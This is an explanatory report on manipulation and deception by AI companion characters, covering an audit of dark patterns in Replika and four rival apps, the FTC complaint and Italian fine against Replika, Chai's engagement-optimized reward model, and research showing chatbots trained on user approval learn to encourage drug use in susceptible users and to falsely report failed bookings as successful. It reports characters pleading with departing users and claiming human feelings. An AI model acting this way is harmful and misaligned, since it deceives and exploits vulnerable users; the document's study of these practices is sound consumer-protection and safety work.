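# Manipulation and deception by AI companion characters: false claims to be human, selling through the relationship, and harm to consumers

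## What companion characters are, how they make money, and what counts as deceiving or manipulating a user

An AI companion character is a chatbot with a lasting name, personality and history that a company offers as a friend, romantic partner, confidant or adviser. Users talk with it by text or voice, and many return to the same character for months. Two of the best-known products are Replika, an app that gives each user one companion, and Character.AI, where people talk with characters that other users wrote. Critics mainly object that some characters tell users they are human, or talk as if they had a body and a life outside the chat, and that companies earn money from users' attachment, which gives them a reason to deepen it whether or not users benefit.

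*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes companions from other conversational software by their purpose, which is sustained social and emotional interaction rather than answering single questions. Early chatbots such as ELIZA, from the 1960s, followed scripts, and users soon ran into their limits. Limits are much harder to notice in software that can hold a long, open-ended conversation and adapt to what the user wrote last week.

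### How a company builds a character

A companion character runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model has no settled name or past of its own, so someone writes a persona, a set of instructions that gives the character a name, an age, a manner of speaking and a backstory. The app places this text ahead of the conversation every time the model produces a reply. The same model can play a shy student or a family doctor depending on the persona, and nothing in this setup checks whether the persona is true.

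The app also supplies the character's memory. It saves earlier messages, or short notes on them (a sister's name, an exam on Thursday), and feeds the relevant ones back to the model later, so that on Friday the character can ask how the exam went. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that this persistence makes a system something people can relate to, unlike a one-off exchange.

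Users can often choose the character's face, voice, gender, age and background. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a Replika feature that uses the phone camera to show the companion in the user's room. It also describes an app called Nika AI, whose companions write a journal entry expressing feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. Many apps also send unprompted messages, which serve as marketing reminders but look to the user like a friend getting in touch.

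Products differ in who writes the persona. Replika's maker supplies the basic character and the user adjusts it. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) explains that on Character.AI and similar platforms, anyone can write a character in plain language and share it. This makes it harder to assign blame, because a stranger may have typed "licensed therapist" into a persona, while the company runs the model that plays the character and the catalogue that displays it.

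Other companions are part of products with wider uses. Meta has put characters into Messenger, in the same list of chats as a user's friends, and many people instruct a general assistant such as ChatGPT to behave like a partner. In one Reddit community for people with AI partners, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that 36.7% used ChatGPT, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Members of one forum are a poor sample of all users, but the figures show that counting only companion apps can miss a lot of companionship. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) interviewed twenty long-term users, who had also used both companion apps and general-purpose products. The two kinds of product differ in how much they remember and what their safeguards block.

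### How many people and how many apps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of people who report using companion services in the tens of millions. Better figures for the United States come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. A chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), shows that 4% used them for companionship, which is around ten million people. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from a chatbot (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

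Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots vary widely with the question asked. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of US teenagers used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five companion apps, cites another in which 72% had used an AI "companion" at least once and 52% did so regularly. Having ever tried a product is a much lower bar than going to it for comfort, so the larger figures should not be used in place of the smaller ones.

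The usual count of companion apps comes from the analytics firm Appfigures, which found 337 active apps with revenue in mid-2025, 128 of them launched that year (Appetizer Mobile, 2025). The 337 apps took in $82 million in the first half of 2025, or roughly $240,000 each. Rauh and colleagues still used the count of 337 in 2026, alongside figures of 16 active apps in 2022 and 86 in 2024. These figures don't quite agree, because if 128 of the 337 apps were new, the other 209 were older, which is far more than 86. Perhaps the earlier figures count launches rather than active apps. In November 2025, the audit team compiled its own list of just over 130 apps from an earlier survey and searches of the Google Play store.

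Downloads are an even worse guide to how many people use an app. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that Replika has been downloaded more than 30.7 million times but has about 542,000 monthly users, or fewer than two for every hundred downloads.

### Where the money comes from

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie, says in its share prospectus that its consumer products make money from subscriptions, in-app token purchases, and online marketing. These products, which include a video generator as well as Talkie, averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and had about 1.77 million paying users. If the two counts cover comparable periods, about 6% of users paid.

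A company that sells subscriptions earns money when a free user signs up and when a subscriber decides not to cancel. Additional chat brings in no extra revenue, and every reply adds to the company's computing costs. The company's ideal subscriber is therefore attached enough to renew, even if they write only twice a week.

In-app currency encourages smaller impulse purchases. The user buys coins or gems and spends them on an outfit for the character, a picture or a better model. All five apps in the audit had such a currency, and Rauh and colleagues point out that it obscures how much real money the user is spending and leaves unspent balances that draw people back. Advertising, by contrast, rewards engagement itself, meaning how long, how often and how much a person uses the product. HiWaifu, one of the five, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

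Conversations are also valuable as data, for training models among other uses, so companies benefit when users confide more. The privacy policies of two apps in the audit, Linky and Nomi, let the company use data for "any purpose".

None of this proves that a given company exploits anyone. Chen and Hiniker note that dating apps and matchmaking services also make money from people's desire for companionship. But while a dating app introduces its customer to someone else, a companion company supplies the other party to the relationship and influences what that party says. The company can therefore practice commercial steering, which means turning the conversation toward a purchase, a subscription or a sponsor's product.

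### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and dark patterns

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion broadly as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion, usually just called persuasion, openly offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny by exploiting an emotion or a blind spot, or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Rauh and colleagues adopt a definition of a dark pattern as an interface that alters a user's choices or information to benefit the company at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it.

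Suppose Tom tells his companion, Mara, that he may cancel his $15 subscription. Mara replies that he made nine voice calls last month and that the free version has none. If both facts are true, this is persuasion, and Tom can check them and decide. When he hesitates, Mara writes, "I suppose I'll just sit here in the dark, then." This is manipulation, because it relies on guilt and gives Tom no reason to pay. Mara then writes that the price will double for anyone who leaves tonight. This is deception, because the claim is untrue. Tom opens the settings page and finds a bright button marked "Stay with Mara" above a pale grey link for cancelling. The page is a dark pattern, and it would be one even if Mara had never mentioned money.

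Deception and manipulation can overlap. The line that plays on Tom's guilt about leaving Mara in a dark room also contains a falsehood, because there is no dark room. Tom may know this and still feel bad about leaving her there. Manipulation can also be open. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often covert, but the pressure on Tom is in plain view.

A definition of deception that requires a deliberate act may not cover any of the episode with Mara, because no employee wrote her line about the dark and it is disputed whether a language model intends anything. Definitions based on the effect on the user, like the one for dark patterns, suit these products better.

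Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. An attempt at manipulation wrongs a person by trying to bypass their judgment, even if it fails. Whether it also leaves them worse off is a separate question. Their experiments, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how far people changed. Counting manipulative messages in a companion app therefore gives evidence of how the app behaves, but only weak evidence of how it affects users.

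### Degrees of false humanness

The simplest form of false humanness is a character claiming to be a person, for example by answering yes when a user asks whether a human is typing. A user who believes this may make plans that only make sense with a person, such as arranging to meet.

A character can also claim a human qualification or a physical life without saying whether it is human. It might say that it has a psychology licence, works in Lisbon or had a coffee this morning. Profiles in the app Paradot list a job and a home city, as a dating profile would. These claims are as false as a claim to be human, but some matter more than others. Few people will act on a claim about coffee, but a claimed licence gives them a reason to follow the character's advice.

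A character is hardest to judge when it admits to being a machine but still claims to be lonely, to be in love or to need looking after. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people about romances they had with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and found characters asking for care in this way. An AI notice, which tells users they are talking to a machine, doesn't help here because the user already knows. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have feelings, but a company that writes loneliness into a persona has made that feeling up. Leibo and colleagues would set the philosophical dispute aside and ask the practical question of whether the design exploits people's social instincts.

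Fiction complicates the question of what counts as deception. A user who sets up a detective story is not deceived when the detective claims to be human. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 of their 155 chat transcripts because those transcripts consisted entirely of such storytelling. Even among committed users, few may believe that their companion is human. In the Reddit community it studied, *My Boyfriend is AI* classed only 1.3% as treating their companions as fully human. But it classed only 1.9% as keeping a clear line between AI and human, and most members presumably never wrote about the subject.

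### The US tests for deceptive and unfair practices

US law forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the ban. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product. The agency does not have to show that anyone was fooled.

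If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the elderly, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. A disclaimer may not correct a misleading message, particularly when the company's other conduct draws attention away from the disclaimer. The FTC (2016) restated the same test for advertisements that look like ordinary content, and a sponsored remark from a trusted character would be close to that kind of advertisement.

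A practice can be unfair without involving any false claim. Under the U.S. Code (2018), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress added this test to the statute in 1994, following a 1980 letter in which the FTC had explained its approach. According to the letter, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm is not ordinarily enough, though a footnote allows for extreme cases with tangible injury. This is an obstacle for complaints about guilt and heartbreak. But the agency also counted undue influence over highly susceptible buyers as unfair, and it cited a dance studio whose sales teams would not let customers leave the room until they had signed.

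### Four questions for any case

Whatever the product, a case depends on what the character led the user to believe or feel, what the user then did, who gained from it, and who was harmed. Evidence on one of these points does not settle the others. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations from adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the character's judgment, in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the users volunteered their chats and a transcript seldom shows what someone did after closing the app.

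## Replika and four rival apps: using the relationship to sell

Companion apps show their prices, shops and subscription offers on screens around the conversation, so a chat transcript leaves out much of how the companies sell. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues, a team led from Trinity College Dublin, examined those screens in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They picked the five apps with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let the user shape the character. They excluded ChatGPT, Grok and Character.AI, which other researchers were already studying.

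### How the audit worked

In each round, one researcher played the user, following a script on a factory-reset phone with an account that could not be traced to the team. In round one, the tester opened the app for the first time and created an account and one character. In round two, the tester went through everything available without paying, including settings, shops, mini-games and group chats, and sent the character a few exploratory messages. In round three, the tester bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription, tried what it unlocked, and followed the steps to cancel. The tester also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and went back to send a message.

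The team then annotated the recordings using a questionnaire. The questions covered, for example, whether a screen left out information the user needed, whether a statement was obviously false, and whether one button was more prominent than its alternative. Everyone annotated the first round, and the team then dropped or reworded the questions that had not worked. For the other two rounds, two researchers annotated each app independently and then met to match up their notes. The team used pairs to catch more, since two people notice different things on a crowded screen, and did not require them to agree.

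### What the auditors counted

The audit sorted dark patterns into three groups. "Information flow" covered what the app told the user and when, so it included hidden prices. "Choice architecture" covered the options the app offered and how it presented them. The third group held anything else an annotator considered a dark pattern, such as a pop-up advertisement at an awkward moment. The annotators separately recorded human-like design, where the app presented the character as having feelings, a body, a past or an understanding of the user's emotions.

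| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other dark patterns | All dark patterns | Human-like design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 58 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 51 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 | 171 |

The five apps have similar numbers of dark patterns, but their numbers of human-like features vary threefold. Linky has the second-highest number of dark patterns and the fewest human-like features, so an app can evidently sell aggressively without an especially lifelike character. Replika accounts for five of the seven statements that annotators judged obviously false. Linky, Nomi and Replika all made misleading claims about what their characters could do, such as having "infinite" memory.

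Of the 171 instances of human-like design, 61 gave the character inner states such as emotions or desires, and 46 presented it as acting in the physical world. The annotators traced 84 instances to text or images from the model and 67 to the app's interface, and could not separate the two in the other 20. The 67 interface instances matter for deciding who is responsible, because a company can plausibly say that it did not foresee a particular reply, but its own staff designed the interface.

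### From sign-up to subscription

A new Replika user begins with a long questionnaire about what they want from a companion and about their mental health, so the company can learn that someone is lonely or anxious before selling them anything. The app then shows the character as an animated figure in a furnished room and offers a diary of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Some entries seemed to the auditors to encourage the user to disclose more. Signing up also means accepting the terms of service, which in all five apps implied that users alone were responsible for their own safety and for how the service worked, including what the character wrote.

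The characters claimed to be close to the tester very early. They often expressed vulnerability and longing from the start of the conversation, and suggested going out for coffee, taking a walk or watching a film together.

Every app had features whose cost the tester discovered only after taking steps to use them. HiWaifu and Nomi displayed subscription-only features as though they were available, and HiWaifu listed some features as free when the small print set a limit on them. Paradot told the tester that the character was forming memories, but when the tester tapped to read them, a pitch to upgrade appeared instead. Many apps delay showing prices, but Paradot's delay also uses the user's curiosity about what a friend remembers of them.

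Of the 100 choice-architecture patterns, 53 presented the user's options unevenly. About two-thirds of these involved buttons, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a small "X" for declining. Replika also placed the user's character in the background of its subscription screens, and the character expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Without necessarily saying anything false, this makes a payment to a company feel like a kindness to the character, or at least like something the character is watching.

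Replika and Nomi gave too little detail about what a subscription included, such as how many images the user could generate, and paying did not always make this clearer. Paradot promised a companion that would be "smarter, more emotionally aware". The images the tester generated appeared to be of lower quality than those the apps displayed, which is a problem because image generation is often a paid feature.

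Replika has also charged by the message for a more attentive character. Protect Young Eyes, which reviews apps for parents, lists a paid boost to help the character "better read and respond to your emotions", at $1 for 100 messages or $2 for 300. Another option lets the user see and guide the character's "thoughts", at $1 for 50 messages or $2 for 150. The company can therefore profit when users feel misunderstood by the basic character.

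### Coins, levels and daily rewards

Most of the apps sold in-app currency and also gave some away to reward particular behaviour. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users a small amount the first time they opened the app each day. Linky put this reward on its subscription screen, so users who collected it were likely to see the subscription offers daily. Linky and Paradot also rewarded users for switching on notifications, and Paradot and HiWaifu rewarded them for inviting friends. Even the apps without a daily reward encouraged people to come back regularly, for instance by sending unprompted notifications or having a character express worry about the user's absence.

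Some things users can buy with the currency have little to do with companionship. Linky users can spend it on random draws of cards of varying rarity, and Rauh and colleagues describe this as explicit gambling. In Paradot's character editor, white skin tones cost more than any others.

Relationship levels are more specific to companion apps. Replika, Linky and Paradot each score the progress of the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the score, and a higher level unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". In Paradot the user collects "relationship points". Unlike in a friendship between people, the company decides which actions count and what affection they earn, and it can change both. The levels may still seem natural to a user because human friendships also deepen with time spent together.

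The auditors argue that this contradicts the claim that companion apps let people practise realistic social interaction or calm their anxiety in a safe place. They have a point about realism, since real friendships don't involve earning points for turning on notifications. The audit did not study users, so it cannot show whether levels make anyone more anxious.

### Trying to leave

Replika, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu did not explain clearly how to unsubscribe. The tester also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!", and added that it valued their friendship and would miss them deeply. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked why the tester wanted to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but then walked away, and Paradot produced only a portrait with a blank expression.

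These single replies can't show which app is the worst, because the models may answer differently the next time. Experiments on goodbye messages give better evidence of how often characters plead and whether pleading works. Still, the Replika and Linky replies put the tester in the odd position of having to explain closing a company account as if to a friend.

### Linky's mixed inbox

Linky lets its users chat with one another as well as with AI characters. Messages from both appear in notifications and the chat list, and the app does not clearly distinguish them. The auditors could not always tell whether a person or a model had written a message. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and one message offered nude pictures. The tester had registered as a man who wanted to talk to women, but erotic content began to appear before they had stated a preference. Turning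 off the notifications involved at least four settings on two screens.

This can make a character seem human even if the character never claims to be. A user who receives a flirtatious message from an unknown woman may reasonably wonder whether she exists, and the quickest way to find out is to open the app and reply. Users can also mistake a real person for software, and may then tell that person things, or send them pictures, that they would never knowingly share with another user. The AI label would have to be on the message itself, because a notice inside the character's chat would appear only after the user had responded to the notification.

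### How far the counts go

Rauh and colleagues tested new accounts for a short time, so they saw little of how a character's memory develops or what happens at higher relationship levels. The sales tactics a user meets after six months could be milder or more aggressive. The results also describe the apps as they were in November 2025. Companies constantly change their features and models, and popular companion apps often shut down.

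After discussion, annotators still disagreed about 4 of the 87 information-flow patterns, 8 of the 100 in choice architecture, 11 of the 89 others and 5 of the 171 instances of human-like design. These rates are low, but because each pair had already talked through its notes, they do not measure how often two people would flag the same screen on their own. Many of the disputes were about degree, such as whether it is a dark pattern for a character to thank the user for a purchase, or whether a picture of a brain beside the word "memory" is too human-like.

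The totals are also hard to interpret because the team did not run the same questionnaire on dating apps or mobile games, where coins, daily rewards and tiny "X" buttons are familiar. Annotators have more to flag in an app with more screens, and a misleading health claim counts the same as an oversized button. The audit is strong evidence that ordinary new users encounter these practices in popular apps, but weak evidence that Replika is worse than Nomi or that companion apps are worse than other apps.

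As a partial check, the team collected 13,984 Google Play reviews from April 2025 to April 2026. For each app and each type of dark pattern, they used a text-matching program to find the 20 reviews closest to a description of it. After reading them, the team judged that on average only five or six of the 20 were relevant. The relevant complaints were often about money. One Linky reviewer wrote that "you can't cancel subscriptions". Human-like design came up more often in favourable reviews than in critical ones. Many customers like the human-like design that makes the sales tactics effective, so a rule that simply made characters less lifelike would take away something they value.

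### The complaint against Replika

On 28 January 2025, ten months before the audit, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, three US advocacy groups, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika. Their complaint made allegations under the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it did not oblige the agency to act. Adam Billen of Encode called Replika a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

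According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka's advertisements promised vulnerable people therapeutic and emotional benefits that no clinical study had validated. They also made unsupported claims about learning languages and getting financial coaching, and often misstated scientific research. Some carried testimonials from invented users, with real people's social media handles attached to make them look genuine. The groups also say that several advertisements addressed teenagers, although Replika is officially for adults.

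These are the easiest allegations to test, because an investigator can ask Luka for the study behind a claim or the customer behind a testimonial. Besides health benefits, Luka also advertised flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of user reviews complaining of unwanted sexual messages from Replika, reproduces such advertisements from the summer of 2024. Many of the reviewers blamed Luka for the messages, and some said its sexualised advertising had contributed to them.

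The groups also allege that Replika's design induces emotional dependence. They argue that Luka made its characters as human-like as possible, and that this deceives users into unhealthy attachments to a commercial product, putting their mental health, finances and social lives at risk. They consider young and neurodivergent people especially vulnerable. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Replika characters tried to speed up the relationship by "giving presents" and starting conversations about confessing love. Users grew attached in as little as two weeks. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, calls these tactics "love-bombing".

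This allegation is harder to fit to the legal test for deception, because Replika sells itself as an AI companion and a user can become dependent on it without any false belief about what it is. But Chow also reports that the company boasted in its advertisements of users forgetting they were talking to an AI. Such advertisements disclose that the product is software but present forgetting this as a benefit.

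In one example from the complaint that Chow describes, the character sends the user a blurred "romantic" image, and when the user clicks on it, a pop-up encourages them to buy the premium version. The complaint also alleges that characters send messages about upgrading during especially emotional or sexual parts of a conversation.

The blurred image works the same way as Paradot's hidden memories, but at a more intimate moment. The character appears to offer something personal, and the user discovers the price only after accepting. The price may be accurate, but if the allegation is true, the timing makes the offer manipulative, because it arrives when the user is aroused or upset and would have to break off the exchange to decline. The Dublin audit can't establish whether Replika does this routinely, because a tester who sends a few exploratory messages is unlikely to reach such a moment.

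### What the company and the FTC did

Replika did not respond to several requests for comment from Chow, who was reporting for TIME. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had answered some earlier criticisms of the app in 2024 by arguing that nobody can account for everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had improved a great deal. This is a reasonable reply to complaints about a model's unexpected remarks, but it does not address testimonials or upgrade pop-ups, which a company can review before customers see them. In an interview for MindSite News' *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026), Kuyda argued that industry standards, rather than lawmakers, should guide how AI therapy apps develop.

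The FTC does not appear to have announced any action against Luka over the complaint, but in September 2025 it opened a wider inquiry into companion products, which includes its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025). Chow had doubted from the start that the agency would be receptive. Its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written in 2024 that regulators should avoid sorting emotional responses into permitted and prohibited ones. He was discussing targeted advertising, but the same view would count against the allegation about dependence, though less so against a case about invented testimonials.

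### What Italy's fine punished

Italy has penalized Luka more heavily, at least nominally, but over personal data. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order temporarily barring Luka from processing the data of people in Italy. It cited risks to minors, including replies that were unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. Luka blocked the app in Italy. That June, the authority agreed to suspend the order if Luka met a list of conditions, including an updated privacy policy, an age check at registration and a way to report inappropriate replies.

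According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that imposed the fine, Luka told the authority in March 2023 that it had restricted sexual conversations to people who were already active users on 1 February. In June it proposed a free version for Italy and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content. Luka presented the charge as a safeguard, because users would have to enter payment card details, which would be an additional check on age. That may be true, but users would also have had to pay for romantic content. Rauh and colleagues cite the distress that followed Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as a sign of how much leverage such content gives a company over its users.

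The fine was €5 million, and the Garante announced it on 19 May 2025. It punished three failings, all as they stood on 2 February 2023:

- Luka had not identified a legal basis for the ways in which Replika processed personal data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects.
- It had no mechanism for verifying age, either at registration or during use, even though it said that it excluded minors.

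The authority also found that Luka's later age checks were still deficient and ordered the company to make its data processing comply with the law.

That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data across the European Union. According to the EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, Luka infringed the articles on lawful and transparent processing, the information a company must give people, collecting no more data than necessary, and building data protection into a product. The emergency order had also cited the articles on children's consent and on sensitive data such as health records, but the EDPB does not list either among the infringements behind the fine.

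None of the three failings concerns false advertising, emotional dependence or upgrades during intimate conversations. A company could satisfy the Garante and still place the user's companion behind the subscription screen. The failing over age checks is closest to the US complaint, since both concern teenagers using a product that is nominally for adults.

During the investigation, Luka had told the Garante that it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing. It did not immediately comment on the fine, according to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The Garante noted that an appeal was pending. It also opened a separate investigation into the data used to train Replika's language model, asking Luka which kinds it had used and whether it had anonymized them.

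## Chai: training characters to keep people talking

If a company trains its model on whatever keeps users in the app, a character's replies can become manipulative in consistent ways, even though nobody writes them in advance. The best-documented early case is Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how Chai Research, the company behind the app, trained its characters to keep people talking.

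### How the method worked

Chai started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature. The team had found that ordinary dialogue data produced bland replies.

Next, the team needed to know which replies users found engaging. Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so the team used behavior already recorded in the chat logs. The simplest label scored a reply 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if the conversation ended there. A second label recorded whether the user had pressed the button for a different reply. The team also tried star ratings, which helped less, perhaps because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars.

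The team then trained a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that reads the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimates how likely that reply is to earn a 1. Each time a user writes, the chatbot drafts several replies and the app sends the one with the highest estimate:

r\* = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N}

where R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, the conversation so far)

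Here y is the label, N is the number of drafts (normally four), and "argmax" picks the draft with the largest R. The chatbot itself stays the same.

Suppose a user writes at eleven at night that she has to sleep because she starts work at seven. The chatbot drafts four replies, and the reward model gives them these invented scores:

| Draft reply | Estimated chance that she writes back |
|---|---|
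| Good night, sleep well. | 0.22 |
| Good luck tomorrow! | 0.35 |
| What's happening at work? | 0.61 |
| Already? I was just about to tell you something. | 0.78 |

The app sends the last one. This can happen without anyone at Chai writing a rule about goodbyes, because under the simplest label the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, even if it was a kind good night to someone who needed to sleep.

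Selection can also make a rare habit common. If one draft in ten is clingy and the reward model always scores clingy drafts highest, users get a clingy reply 34% of the time when it picks from four drafts (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of the time when it picks from sixteen. Chai found that going from four drafts to sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it stayed with four because extra drafts cost money and slow replies put users off.

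### What happened to Chai's users

Chai tested the method on its customers by randomly assigning some to a chatbot with a reward model and others to the same chatbot without one. It followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days to measure retention, meaning whether people came back.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
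|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13. In other tests, a reward model with more training data lengthened conversations by 51%, and the best result reported in the paper's abstract is 70%.

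The second row is the most favourable to Chai. Avoiding replies that users rejected raised retention twice as much as predicting whether they would write back, but barely lengthened their chats. Part of the gain therefore probably came from better replies. But users may also accept a reply because it flatters them. Irvine and colleagues measured neither manipulation nor how users felt afterwards, so their results can't distinguish better replies from flattering ones.

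In the experiments, more data helped more than a larger reward model. Training on ten times as many logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times as large added 5 points. A company with many users therefore has an advantage in this kind of training, and the training brings it more users to learn from.

### Training for engagement since 2023

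Chai has kept the same goal. Its later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), judges a combination of chat models by user retention and engagement. Chai Research's *Applied Research* page lists newer training methods and ties better AI to "monetization and engagement", and the company describes a talk about its models as "optimizing for user retention". A second-hand account hints at the effect of such training. According to VoiceRank's summary of a podcast episode that Chai sponsored, the guests discussed an AI that began ending every message with a question after engagement training. One would expect that habit from rewarding replies that get an answer.

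Meta has published a much fuller account in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested eight of them on the public between July 2024 and April 2025, comparing each with its predecessor for a week. Seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth (roughly the share of days on which people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (the amount of use among those who used them at all).

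Meta based its main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were. It optimized one version too heavily for reward. The reward model for user traffic scored that version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims to keep that rate below 65%. It tracked qualities of replies including length, emojis, positive tone and needless refusals, but not manipulation or dependence.

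### What models learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from thumbs-up ratings. These seem a safer target than time spent, since they at least record that the user was pleased. The researchers had a small Meta model with existing safety training chat with users simulated by other language models, which approved or disapproved of its replies. After each round, they trained the model towards the approved conversations and away from the others.

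In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as wanting to take drugs, and approved if it supported the urge. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users disliked hearing about errors. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model could read a short background on each user, which implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. A check of fifty random conversations would find one susceptible user on average. The background was a strong clue, but the team reports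 the same result without telling the model that these users were gullible. A companion app's memory could supply many clues about which users are susceptible.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

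The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers determined what those users approved of. The results therefore show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

In Meta's report, Nie and colleagues found that real users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery. They used these predictions to help choose training examples, but decided against rewarding the chatbot for them directly. Training a chatbot to be warm can have a similar effect. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) cites experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which warmer models became less reliable and readier to tell people what they wanted to hear, especially when users expressed vulnerability.

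User feedback could correct this if users noticed manipulation and objected to it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) gave 150 people two tasks with a chatbot that followed a partly manipulative script. Of these participants, 80% flagged none of the manipulative turns. Participants flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time, yet followed the recommendations that came with it 77% of the time. Real-time warnings from a separate program cut the rate at which people followed steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%.

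### Dark patterns in general models

Many characters run on general-purpose models, which may be manipulative before any companion company trains them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Other language models judged that 48% of the answers, on average, contained one. The rate was 77% for user retention, which the paper defines as a chatbot trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is.

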